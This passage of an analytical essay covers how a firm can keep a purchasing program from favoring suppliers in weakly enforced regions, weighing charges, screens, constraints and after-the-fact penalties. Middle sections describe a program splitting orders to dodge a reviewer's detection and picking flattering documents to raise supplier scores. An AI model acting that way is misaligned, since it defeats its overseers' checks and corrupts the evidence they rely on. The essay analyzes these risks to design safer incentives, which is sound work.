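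The charge of 8 achieves nearly the same average enforcement as the screen and costs about 3 less per order, because a plant with very cheap power can still win. But roughly a third of the winners will have below-average enforcement, which the screen rules out. A firm that mainly wants to change where its money goes on average may prefer the charge, while a firm that could lose its market over one bad shipment needs the screen.

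The right charge also depends on what the firm wants to correct. In the polysilicon variant of the model, 3 of the 6 points came from weak enforcement and 3 from energy that happened to be cheaper in the same places. A charge of 3 removes the advantage suppliers gain from weak enforcement, but the chosen supplier is still 0.66 below average. To stop the program from favoring weakly enforced places at all, the firm has to charge 6, which also penalizes suppliers for legitimately cheaper energy.

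Unlike the other remedies, an exact charge reduces the program's information about enforcement. A raw quote carried 0.32 bits about enforcement, compared with 0.04 bits after a charge of 4 and none after a charge of 6. However, the firm has to apply the charge outside the program. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) shows how developers can cancel the influence of a revealing feature inside a predictor, but the method requires giving the predictor that feature, which for the solvent program would be the enforcement score.

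### How two prices reveal the score

The program can also get the score by accident if it sees both the raw price and the corrected one:

corrected price − raw price = −cE.

Suppose a plant quotes 82 and the program receives a corrected price of 91. Dividing the difference of 9 by the charge of 6 gives a score of exactly −1.5. If the program isn't given the size of the charge, the differences still rank all the suppliers correctly. The program recovers the firm's score, including any mistakes in it.

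This could easily happen in a real company if the purchasing program gets corrected quotes but the accounting system sends it invoices with the amounts actually paid, or a supplier repeats its original quote in an e-mail. The program could also estimate the score from old quotes, though less precisely. If each plant's price has typically moved by 4 since then, independently of the others, the average over 16 plants in a province is off by about 1, and the estimate of the province's score is off by about 0.17. A price reader would never do the subtraction, so the leak matters only for a program that learns and has some use for the score, such as predicting seizures.

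Lenders have a similar problem with data that reveal a protected characteristic. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of the length of a credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. His method adds a correction to such a feature and gives the lending model only the corrected value. It computes the correction from the applicant's other features, which the model also receives, so a flexible enough model could in principle recover the correction and undo it. Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it wouldn't detect this.

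### Giving the program scores and a constraint

The firm could also give the program every supplier's enforcement score and forbid it to buy from suppliers that score below some value. If a programmer writes this as a fixed rule, the program applies the same screen itself. It can then tell apart two suppliers with equal quotes, which meets half of the working standard for knowing about enforcement. It doesn't meet the other half, because it can't use the score to answer any other question.

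A program that learns or plans ahead may start to model enforcement. If a supplier must still have an acceptable score at the end of a three-year contract, the program benefits from predicting how scores change, and the best predictions may come from inspectors' budgets and new statutes. A price reader gradually becomes an enforcement modeler as its developers add such inputs.

Requiring a minimum average score also creates an incentive to raise the scores of lax plants. Suppose a lax plant charges 80 a ton and scores −1, a strict plant charges 90 and scores +1, and the firm requires an average score of at least 0. The cheapest plan for 100 tons buys half from each and costs 8,500. If the lax plant's score rises to −0.8, the program can buy 55.6 tons there and save 56. It saves the same amount whether the plant hired a safety officer or just sent in a better certificate. If the program can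 choose which documents reach the people who assign the scores, it can lower its costs by choosing flattering ones.

The constraint is acceptable if the program can only pick from a list and can't influence the scores. A number for each province contains nothing about how inspectors think or which of them take bribes. The constraint may even be preferable if the firm needs to foresee crackdowns, because a program that reads only prices can't do that.

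### Penalizing bad choices afterward

Governments already penalize importers after the fact. Messenger (2026) reports in *Forced labour laws increasingly used as geopolitical lever* that authorities are interrupting billions of dollars of imports under forced labor laws. A firm could similarly charge its program's account whenever an order turns out to come from a lax plant.

A price reader wouldn't respond to a later charge, because nothing in it connects the charge to an earlier order. The firm would have to add a component that learns to predict penalties. That component would probably pick up differences in enforcement even if nobody supplied an enforcement score. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains that when a hidden characteristic is associated with what a model predicts, any sufficiently accurate model reproduces the association.

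The program may also learn how to avoid penalties without changing suppliers. Suppose a reviewer at the firm investigates a quarter of large orders and one in twenty small ones, and fines the program 60 for each lax order found. The lax plant charges 90 per shipment and the strict plant 100. A large lax order costs 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 105 on average, so the program should switch to the strict plant. But if it splits the shipment into two small orders, for 2 extra in handling, the cost is

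90 + 2 + 2 × 0.05 × 60 = 98.

A program that tries different order sizes could discover this without any concept of a reviewer. Everitt and colleagues call the problem an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can affect a variable and gain by doing so. The variable here is detection. They discuss a recommender system that can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that changing opinions no longer increases its reward.

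The solvent firm could likewise charge 15 for every shipment from a lax plant, whatever the order size and whether or not the reviewer looks at it, so splitting orders would gain nothing. This is the same as the charge for weak enforcement, except that it is applied after the order instead of before it. Penalties that depend on detection are safer if the program cannot change the chance of detection, and most dangerous if the program writes its own customs forms.

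### Which remedy for which system

For a price reader, the charge is usually enough. If some suppliers are unacceptable at any price, a screen is also needed to remove them before the system compares prices. The system is still a price reader after either change.

A proxy learner needs retraining on corrected prices, or it will keep shortlisting suppliers using patterns it learned from the old ones. Deleting the origin column won't fix this, because a supplier's size and paperwork can stand in for its province. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes removing protected attributes as ineffective for the same reason: other features encode the same information.

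Hiding scores from an enforcement modeler achieves little, since it can estimate enforcement from fines and seizures. The firm should give it a constraint or a charge that doesn't depend on detection, and take away choices such as ports and labels. The same applies to a language model, which probably contained information about labor inspection before the firm bought it. Keeping unapproved suppliers off the list is also safer than asking the model to avoid them.

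### What to monitor afterward

The effect of enforcement on price can change while the charge stays the same. If a glut reduces the effect from 6 to 3, a charge of 6 is too high, and the chosen supplier averages 0.66 above normal. The firm should re-estimate the effect regularly, using all the quotes it receives, not only the winning ones.

An overall correlation of zero does not rule out a problem in part of the price range. Sharma's test flags any range of values that reveals too much about group membership. If 20% of suppliers are uninspected and the firm wants to flag evidence that multiplies the odds of a supplier being uninspected by ten, the threshold is (10 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 71%. The test would then flag a band of very low corrected prices in which three quarters of the suppliers are uninspected.

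The firm also needs evidence that wasn't used to calculate the score. Suppose the score contains random errors as large as the real differences in enforcement. A charge of 6 still brings the chosen supplier's true enforcement to the average, but its score will be 1.12 above average, because the program tends to choose suppliers whose scores are too high. A manager who watches only the scores will see an improvement that isn't there. Coached audits cause a different error. If they make every plant look a third closer to average than it is, a charge of 6 has the effect of a charge of 4. Unannounced visits to a random sample of winning suppliers can reveal both problems.

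After adding scores or penalties, the firm should repeat the equal-price and concealment tests, because the program may have become a different kind of system. The firm should also look more closely at smaller orders or new ports that cost more for no obvious reason.

Finally, someone has to follow what happens at the plants the firm drops, because a screen that removes a supplier from a list does nothing for the affected workers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says that when a company receives a complaint of forced labor, it should make sure those workers have access to full and effective remedies.
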